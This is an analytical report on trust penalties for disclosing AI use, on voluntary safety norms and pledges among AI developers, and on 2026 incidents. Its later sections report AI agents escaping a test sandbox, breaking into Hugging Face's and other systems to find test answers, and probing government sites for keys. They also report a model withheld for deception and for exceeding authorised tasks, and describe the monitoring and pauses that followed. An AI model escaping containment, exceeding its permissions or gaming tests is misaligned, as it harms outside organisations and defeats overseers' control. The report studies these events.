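In each of 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in total, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trusted someone less if that person disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that in these experiments, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

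Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure, for example by saying that AI had only proofread their work, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It fell somewhat less among people who liked technology. Schilke and Reimann argue that trust fell because people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so AI-assisted work seems less legitimate to them. Trust fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use.

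*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, with 4,439 participants, on how people judge colleagues and job candidates. Dolan (2025) describes the experiments in detail in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

| Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 497 | Imagined using either AI or an ordinary software tool at work | Those with AI expected to seem lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell others |
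| 1,215 | Rated employees who had help from AI, help from a person or no help | They rated AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent |
| 1,718 | Chose whom to hire, with their own pay depending on the candidate's performance | People who didn't use AI favoured candidates who didn't either; frequent users preferred daily users |
| 1,006 | Judged candidates for manual or digital tasks | The penalty disappeared when the task was digital and clearly suited AI |

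All of these were first impressions of strangers, formed online. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker for a colleague with a long record of hard work.

In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review identical code. Those who believed that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues found that the age and gender of the employees they described made no difference. The results may differ because Acar and colleagues studied one profession, while Reif and colleagues described many kinds of job.

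People react to the label in other settings too. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment in which bots were better than humans at getting their partners to cooperate. The bots lost that advantage once their partners knew they were bots.

### Why the norm rewards hiding

People generally assume that it is right to be open about using AI, as Schilke and Reimann write in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025). Yet the same people trust someone less for being open. Suppose disclosure costs a person an amount of trust d, exposure by somebody else costs a larger amount x, and the chance of exposure is q. Keeping quiet then costs qx on average, so disclosure is the better choice only if

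q > d / x.

If being found out harms a worker twice as much as disclosing AI use, the worker does better to keep quiet unless the chance of being found out is at least 50%. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 25%. For a report or an email that someone has edited carefully, the chance is probably far below 25%.

The trap may also keep itself going. If careful users say nothing, others will mostly hear about AI use when someone leaves in a fake reference. AI use will then continue to look like a sign of sloppiness, and d will stay high.

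Schilke and Reimann suggest that an organisation can either enforce a disclosure rule strictly with AI detectors, which raises q, or treat AI use as normal, which lowers d. If the detectors make mistakes, strict enforcement will also punish people who used no AI. Without any intervention, d may fall anyway, because frequent AI users in Reif and colleagues' experiments were less inclined to think other users lazy. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) argues that as AI becomes standard, people will infer less from a colleague's use of it. But by then there may also be little point in disclosing AI use, just as nobody discloses using a spellchecker.

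### Baronchelli's predictions

Baronchelli wrote in May 2023, four months after journals had settled the authorship question, so that outcome can't count as a successful forecast, and later events are a better test.

Baronchelli expected a long contest between norms and then a sudden winner. Wikipedia comes closest to this pattern, with three years of failed proposals followed by overwhelming support. But its editors were debating a drafted text in one open discussion, unlike the players in the naming game. In journals, disclosure norms are still competing after almost four years. This doesn't refute Baronchelli's prediction, which would be hard to refute because he set no deadline.

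Baronchelli also expected institutions to copy whoever moved first or had the most prestige. *Nature* predicted that other publishers would take a similar position on authorship, and they did. *Nature* and *Science* had comparable prestige but different policies on AI-written text, and *Science* later moved towards the more permissive one. Prestige can't explain that change, but permission with disclosure may simply have been more workable than a ban.

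The worry about people whose first language isn't English is partly justified. They have more reason to use AI to polish their prose, and Schilke and Reimann's results imply that people will trust them less if they admit to using it even for proofreading. Early detectors made matters worse. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which wrongly flagged an average of 61% as AI-written. But the strict norm that Baronchelli feared has loosened in some important places. Springer Nature no longer asks authors to declare AI copy-editing, and Wikipedia's ban exempts it.

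Baronchelli doubted that universities' outright bans would last and expected more nuanced rules to replace them. *Science* did relax its policy, but Wikipedia's editors, who had thought a ban too harsh, later adopted one. Baronchelli also wondered whether, in two years' time, readers would be annoyed by his imperfect English or suspicious if a machine had corrected it. Schilke and Reimann's experiments, published two years later, suggest that readers would be suspicious if he told them about the correction.

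### Visible breaches and hidden ones

These norms took hold fastest in communities whose members could see a breach and exclude the person responsible. An editor can see an AI's name in a paper's list of authors and refuse to print it. Wikipedia records who added every sentence, and anyone can check the citations. But in an office, a manager usually can't tell whether a report started as chatbot output. Disapproval there seems to affect whether people admit to using AI more than whether they use it. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026) cites a survey in which the fear of seeming lazy was among employees' main concerns about using AI, and the Fuqua School of Business's *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* reports that the social penalty can lead employees to hide their use.

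When people can't tell whether someone used AI, they have mostly punished bad results instead. ArXiv suspends authors for invented references, and teachers mark down unsupported claims. This works as long as someone notices the bad results in time to correct them. English Wikipedia took more than three years to agree on its ban, but the delay was tolerable because deleting an article undoes most of the harm.

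The successful communities, such as journals, Wikipedia and open-source projects, also had editors or maintainers, written procedures and the power to exclude people before ChatGPT existed. Their members' disapproval of AI text may have been organic, but the communities enforced it through private governance that had taken years to build.

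## Norms among AI developers and how well they have held

Unlike an editor, who can refuse a paper, an AI developer can't keep a rival's model off the market. If it considers the model unsafe, it can criticise it or offer a safer alternative. Some norms have spread among developers even so. A few practices, such as releasing models in stages and publishing safety tests, began at one company, and others copied them. These are the closest thing the industry has to organic norms. Developers have also signed pledges that governments helped to draft, which are a form of soft law. They have followed the copied practices and the pledges to different degrees.

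### Staged release

Staged release means giving a model to a few users first, or publishing weaker versions first, and widening access as its effects become clearer. OpenAI made the practice well known in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a text in fluent English. OpenAI feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had published a copy about the size of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger for publicity.

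In 2020 OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and let customers use it over the internet, at first admitting them from a waiting list. This allowed the company to watch for misuse and cut off users responsible for it. It also allowed the company to sell access, so from then on OpenAI had a commercial reason to control it.

The norm of limiting access to new AI models weakened when competitors released theirs more widely. In April 2022 OpenAI offered DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from a written description, to a limited number of people and kept a waiting list for others. That August a start-up called Stability AI let anyone download a comparable program, and OpenAI dropped its waiting list the following month. Google had kept its best language models largely to itself, but it rushed to release a chatbot after ChatGPT's success.

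The practice returned in a stricter form in April 2026, when Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the model found thousands of unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks for as little as $50 a run. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI soon followed with its own restricted cybersecurity model, which Foxxe Labs' *The Safety Paradox* dates to 14 April. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless criticised Anthropic's warnings. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* quotes him as calling it "clearly incredible marketing" to announce that one has built a bomb. Critics had said much the same about GPT-2.

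No law required either company to hold back. OpenAI's quick imitation seems to reflect a norm, and computer security has an old norm of telling a program's makers about a flaw before telling the public. But both companies also had reason to fear lawsuits and angry customers if criminals used their models to break into hospitals or banks. Those shared worries could have led them to act alike even if neither cared what the other thought.

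The government soon took over part of the decision. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public. Within days the Commerce Department used its export powers to require a licence for any foreign national using the model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then switched the model off for everyone, though a later version is now on general release. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security specialists signed a letter of protest because defenders had lost the tool too. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

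### System cards and outside testing

A system card is a document that a developer publishes alongside a model, describing what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what went wrong. System cards grew out of the shorter "model cards" that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed in 2019. OpenAI published a long system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and other leading developers came to publish similar documents.

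People's reactions to breaches are the clearest sign that publishing model cards had become a norm. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a card. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 that April, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. When xAI released Grok 4 in July without a card, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticised it publicly, though no authority had written a rule requiring one. xAI published a card in August, but nobody can show that the criticism was the reason.

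Outsiders can easily tell when a model card is missing, so the norm of publishing one takes little effort to enforce. It is harder for them to criticise a card with little detail, because they don't know what the developer left out. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such reports, so recent compliance is poor evidence of the norm's strength.

Outside testing spread in a similar way but still depends more on goodwill. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let a small nonprofit, whose testing team later became the evaluation group METR, check whether the model could act on its own. Anthropic and Google have since used outside testers, and in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. But the developer usually decides who gets access and for how long. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days for work that had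 once taken months. A company under pressure can therefore keep outside testing in name while making it much less useful.

### What companies promised governments

In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

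Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could sign without taking on any duty for the models it sold. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

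Sixteen companies went further at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. By late 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Z.ai and Mistral, which both signed in Seoul, to publish a full one. (Mistral may have given one privately to the EU's AI Office, which the EU's code of practice requires its signatories to do.) The second promise is harder to check, because each company sets its own limits and judges when it has reached them.

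### Three attempts to measure compliance

Wang and colleagues tried to find out whether companies had kept the White House commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what companies promise in their published frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute grades companies on their overall safety practices.

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
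|---|---|---|---|
| What they assessed | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | Wording of safety frameworks | Safety practices generally |
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | Seven reviewers' grades, informed by 37 indicators |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Middle | 53% (average) | 18% (median) | D− (median) |
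| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

Wang and colleagues scored the companies by breaking the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken word for word from the text. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company got one point for an indicator if the researchers found a document showing that it had done what it promised, and zero if they didn't.

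Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a zero can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without saying so. This problem is worst for the study's lowest average score, 17% for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model, so a careful company might not want to reveal how it guards them. Eleven companies scored zero, but some of them barely develop models and had little to guard. Outsiders can't verify whether companies kept this promise, and the 17% doesn't measure how many did.

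A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed anything either. OpenAI, for example, was already testing its models before it signed. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Their scores may reflect a norm among companies that deal with each other repeatedly, or the fact that these companies have the most staff to write reports.

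Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed only the documents, which avoided the problem of hidden conduct. They compared each framework with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low everywhere. No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored nothing on internal audit. In many frameworks, companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as a pause, or would take it "as appropriate".

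A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 54%. This figure is useful because it doesn't depend on whether nuclear-grade standards are realistic for a young industry. Developers could triple the median score just by copying one another, but they have copied the idea of having a framework much more widely than the demanding parts.

The scores have limits. One of the study's authors had also led the work that proposed the standard it used, and the scoring required some judgement. The scores are based on written policies, which may understate or overstate what a company does. Anthropic's 34%, the highest score, was for a policy that the company rewrote within a few months.

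The Future of Life Institute comes closest to assessing conduct because it considers incidents, benchmark results and companies' survey answers as well as their policies. Its reviewers looked at evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D+ for its plans to prevent a catastrophe. Nobody else can reproduce the result, because each reviewer decided how to weight the evidence and the institute keeps their individual grades secret. The institute also campaigns for limits on AI, and a low grade partly reflects disagreement with it, because one of its 37 indicators is whether a company's leaders endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement against building superintelligence.

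### Frameworks that bend

Safety frameworks spread by imitation after Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul, companies then pledged to publish such frameworks, which until then had been a voluntary practice. The companies adopted the same kind of document, but each could rewrite its own.

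Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions and found that some commitments had become weaker or vaguer without a clear justification. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. On 14 May Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and applied it to a new model the same month. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay posted at the time, had already accused the company of retreating from its 2023 policy.

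Developers can also make smaller changes to their policies after breaching them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of its policy allowed six months. Anthropic argued that rushing made the tests worse, which is probably true. Still, a series of sensible changes can leave a standard much lower than anyone would have accepted at the start, as happened with the seals on the space shuttle.

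By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some cited their competitors as a reason. All four had also banned military uses of their models, then reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The customer in this case was a government with a great deal of money to spend, and no law or powerful group of peers rewarded a company for refusing it.

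### Anthropic's new policy of February 2026

Anthropic's pledge to pause was the best known of the four, and people on every side have written about why it ended. The 2023 policy tied safeguards to what models could do. If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter protections ready. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models were advancing faster than its safety procedures.

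Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always included an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through its versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

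Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first list includes keeping its current protections against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to keep governments from stealing a model has moved to the second. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

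- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to prepare for.

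In exchange, Anthropic promised more openness. It publishes a list of safety goals, which it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. At first, outside experts had to review a report only if it covered a highly capable model and left out important information. In April Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, ask for such reviews too. By 8 July it had revised the policy four more times.

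Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced version 3. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to call them safe, and slower studies didn't establish that they were dangerous. Governments had moved slowly, and one company couldn't meet some of the later requirements alone. The research institute RAND had described the highest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if a careful company stopped by itself, careless ones would set the pace.

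Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he thinks the old version distorted how staff assessed risk, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger requirements that were impossible to meet. He also believes the old policy did real good. Making a model resist attempts to extract help with weapons required work from many departments, and he doubts that Anthropic would have managed it without a public target. Karnofsky is an insider with an interest in the matter, but his account is some of the best evidence that a voluntary policy changed what a developer did.

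Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the decision itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for admitting that it wouldn't keep its commitments but argued that breaking them would make later agreements harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable but still wanted the company to face consequences for dropping it. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, one reader wrote that people had chosen careers because of the pledge, and Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stood to become billionaires.

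Williams and Freund first criticised the change but came to see it as better than keeping a pledge nobody would honour. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness.

Competition is the simplest explanation for the change, and the one Anthropic gave. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Government pressure might also explain the change, since the Pentagon was threatening the company at the time, but Karnofsky had been arguing for it for about a year. The law doesn't explain it, because nothing in SB 53 or the EU's code prevented Anthropic from keeping a stricter policy.

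### The pledge as a repeated game

The condition for keeping a norm, δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), helps show why a promise to pause is hard to sustain. R is now a developer's payoff if all developers pause when their models become dangerous, and P is its payoff if none do. T is its payoff if it continues while the others pause, and k is the number of rounds before the others find out.

Suppose a round lasts three months, R is 3 and P is 1. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. If developers expect about eight more rounds before someone gains a decisive lead, δ is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. Training happens in private, so it might take a year to discover that a rival has kept training. Then k is 4, δᵏ is about 0.59, and holding back is the better choice only if T is below about 5.8, which is less than twice R. If inspectors could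 detect cheating within three months, holding back would be the better choice for any T up to 17.

These payoffs are invented, but the effect of k doesn't depend on them much. Faster detection would let developers resist a far larger temptation without becoming any more patient or honest.

The formula also assumes that everyone is holding back to begin with. Under its old policy, Anthropic would start with strict safeguards and relax them if others fell short. Williams and Freund note that version 3 reverses this. Anthropic now starts from a lower level and does more if others do or if it is clearly ahead. If every developer in a close race followed the new rule, each would wait for proof that the others had stopped, and none would stop. The leading companies' recent statements supporting a pause have the same weakness, because no company has promised to go first, as the Future of Life Institute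 observes.

Anthropic also acted before any competitor had forced it to, much as players in a repeated game who know which round is the last stop cooperating before they reach it.

Karnofsky rejects part of this analysis. He doesn't regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he never expected voluntary policies to bring about a pause. If some developers would rather everyone raced than everyone stopped (P is larger than R for them), faster detection won't help, and only someone with power over them could make them stop.

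### When developers hold back

Developers have sometimes given up money or attention for the sake of caution. The most costly example may be Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions. The company objected to fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. It refused despite government pressure and without any legal requirement to do so, probably because of its own principles and its reputation with staff and customers. Many developers were seeking military work, so the refusal wasn't an industry norm.

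In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI also paused work on its strongest models that month.

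A norm may have played a part, since a company that publishes test results has to expect its peers to read them. But a deceptive assistant is also a bad product, and one that exceeds its instructions could expose its maker to lawsuits. SB 53 also legally required OpenAI to follow its own framework, although no public evidence shows that the framework required this decision. The delay was also short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Still, the episode shows that a leading developer will miss a planned release over safety results, which a simple model of the race would not predict.

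The strongest example of two rivals showing restraint together concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish how they found the weaknesses, although publication would have brought considerable scientific credit.

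Security researchers have long had a norm of giving defenders time, and the companies appealed to good practice in the field. But they also consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, presented the companies' conduct as what they had promised in the White House accord. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the National Security Agency has disputed reports that it asked the companies to pause this research. Neither company announced a pause, and they warned in their statement that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries.

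The companies held back publication and kept working. This was also clearly in their interest, because their own systems rely on the same vulnerable methods, which they plan to replace by mid-2027. Anyone who published the attack would be among its victims, which meets one of the conditions under which norms hold best. Government pressure and self-interest together explain what the companies did at least as well as a norm among developers does.

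A more ambitious kind of restraint is still only a proposal. In an essay of 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, according to Faisal (2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

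Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text before later training. A lower score means better prediction. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. The logarithm of the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics.

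Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's figures and two objections. He said each developer tests on different code, so their scores aren't comparable. He also said a limit on this measure would push developers to improve models through reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good answers, which he thought might be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, for example, both have prediction scores of about 0.904, but Anthropic's index of overall capability puts them at 127 and 142.5.

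The exchange was unusual because competitors openly discussed how to limit themselves when no law obliged them to. They may have hoped to shape future legislation or reassure a worried public. They may also have been sincere, since the race model implies that each developer would be better off if all of them were bound. But so far nobody has agreed to stop at any particular point. An agreement between rivals to limit what they produce may violate American competition law, so they would probably need the government's approval for a firm deal. They would also need a measure they all accept and someone to check it. OpenAI's essays named no outside verifier. Kaplan suggested placing independent evaluators inside the companies, where they would discover breaches sooner.

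## Whether mistakes with powerful AI can be corrected in time

Discovering a breach sooner helps only if somebody can still repair the damage. Norms improve by trial and error, as people see a mistake, work out what caused it and start to disapprove of it. They usually need several mistakes to learn from, so the group has to survive each one. Email users could learn from millions of unwanted messages. A society that suffered an engineered pandemic, or lost control of a powerful AI system, might not get another chance to correct its norms.

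The three positions therefore disagree about whether small, visible AI failures will come before large, permanent ones, and whether people can respond in between.

### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation shows how likely irreversible harm has to be before a rule is worth having now, with everything measured in years of the benefit people get from AI.

- h is the yearly chance of irreversible harm if norms alone govern AI.
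- r is the share of that chance that the rule removes.
- L is the loss if the harm happens, in years of benefit.
- c is the share of each year's benefit that the rule costs.

Each year, the rule removes a chance of h × r of losing L, and it costs c. It is worth having if

h × r × L > c.

Suppose the harm would wipe out 100 years of benefit, and the rule halves the risk but reduces the yearly benefit by 5%. The threshold for h is then 0.05 / (0.5 × 100), or 0.1% a year, which is about 1% over a decade. If the rule removes only 5% of the risk because the legislature knows too little, the threshold rises to 1% a year, or nearly 10% over a decade.

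These inputs are invented, and experience so far helps little in estimating h. About four years have passed since ChatGPT's release without an irreversible disaster. The chance of that is 99.6% if h is 0.1%, 96% if h is 1%, and still 66% even if h is 10%. Barkett and colleagues would treat past releases as "precedent rather than proof" and require new evidence of safety for each generation of models.

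The result also depends heavily on L. A disaster that killed much of humanity would be far worse than losing 100 years of AI's benefits. If L is 10,000, a rule that halves the risk passes the test when h is only 0.001%, so nearly any rule that reduces the danger looks worthwhile. But r can be negative. A rule that slowed careful developers and left careless ones alone might increase the danger, and with so much at stake, even a small increase would be terrible. Very high stakes therefore make it more important to know whether legislators can write a rule that helps, but they don't settle whether to make rules early.

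### What waiting does to a rule

Waiting can raise r because legislators learn what they need to regulate. A law written in 2023 might well have focused on what happens after a model is released. By August 2026, legislators knew that a model could harm outsiders while its developer was still testing it.

Suppose h is 2% a year and L is still 100. A weak rule that removes 5% of the risk is available now, and two years of experience would produce a good rule that removes half of it. Either rule would reduce the yearly benefit by 5%. The table treats each year separately, although an irreversible disaster could happen only once.

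| What the legislature does | Net gain over ten years, in years of benefit |
|---|---|
| Passes the good rule at once, if it somehow knows enough | 9.5 |
| Passes the weak rule now and replaces it after two years | 7.7 |
| Waits two years, then passes the good rule | 7.6 |
| Passes the weak rule now and never replaces it | 0.5 |

It makes little difference whether the legislature passes the weak rule or waits, if the good rule arrives on time. But if the weak rule blocks the good one, most of the gain disappears. This is a realistic danger, since Parliament took 31 years to free light vehicles from the Locomotive Act. An expiry date or a compulsory review would reduce it.

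Waiting can also lower r. Barkett and colleagues argue that every year of progress widens the gap between what laboratories and outsiders can assess. Legislators learn from experience only if somebody records it and tells them. A duty to report incidents, like the one in California's SB 53, may prevent few accidents by itself, but it imposes little burden and should improve later rules.

### What each position has to believe

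People can accept that AI could do harm and still favor relying on norms before formal rules. They may believe that h is below the threshold, that any rule a legislature could write today would barely reduce h, or that smaller failures will come before larger ones and frighten companies into changing.

Besides believing that AI is dangerous, advocates of early rules must think that a rule available now would remove enough of the danger to justify its drawbacks, and that it wouldn't block a better rule.

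The middle position works only if the first serious warning comes long enough before the first irreversible harm for companies to settle on a practice and legislatures to write it into law. California required safety frameworks sixteen months after companies promised them in Seoul, and that was quick. The warning would therefore have to come more than a year before the harm, unless companies' voluntary practice contains the danger in the meantime.

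### The Hugging Face incident

Events in 2026 gave some indication of how fast companies and governments respond. In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software. The models had weaker safeguards than the versions customers use, and they ran in an environment that was meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

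No one had told the agents to do this. They were mostly looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

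OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related breakdown in early July didn't know how significant this was, so they repaired the affected system and let the tests resume. By 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, three days before an internal alarm led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first sighting, and disclosed its role the next day.

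The remedy, automated monitoring, wasn't new either. OpenAI already used it on much of its training, but not on these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The disclosure prompted at least one competitor to look for similar problems. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) recounts that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and reported on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems. A setup mistake had given the models live internet access, although Anthropic had told them they were in a closed simulation.

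### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Forlini describes this as the first time the company had paused part of its development over safety. Other research continued, but the largest planned training run stayed on hold.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face incident as one reason for the pause. The other was Astra, an unreleased model that had not been involved in the incident. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. So OpenAI was partly reacting to an accident and partly following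 a rule it had already written.

OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

In September another research model reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

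The public learned on 25 September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. Condon (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents found developer keys for Department of Education data. Agents also took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. No private information seems to have leaked. OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

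By 18 November OpenAI was training its research models without live internet access and using teams of models to test the barriers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. If a model reaches the internet anyway, the system should now pause the work automatically. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In the summer, staff had needed eight weeks to understand the agents' behaviour, and in September they needed a few hours to stop a model.

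General law was slower to respond. EconoTimes reported on 18 November that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments. Four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the state wants a court to order safeguards.

### The order on Claude Fable 5

Officials can act much faster than legislatures or courts when they already have the power they need. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available only to selected organisations. Anthropic shut out all users because it couldn't check their nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security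 concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

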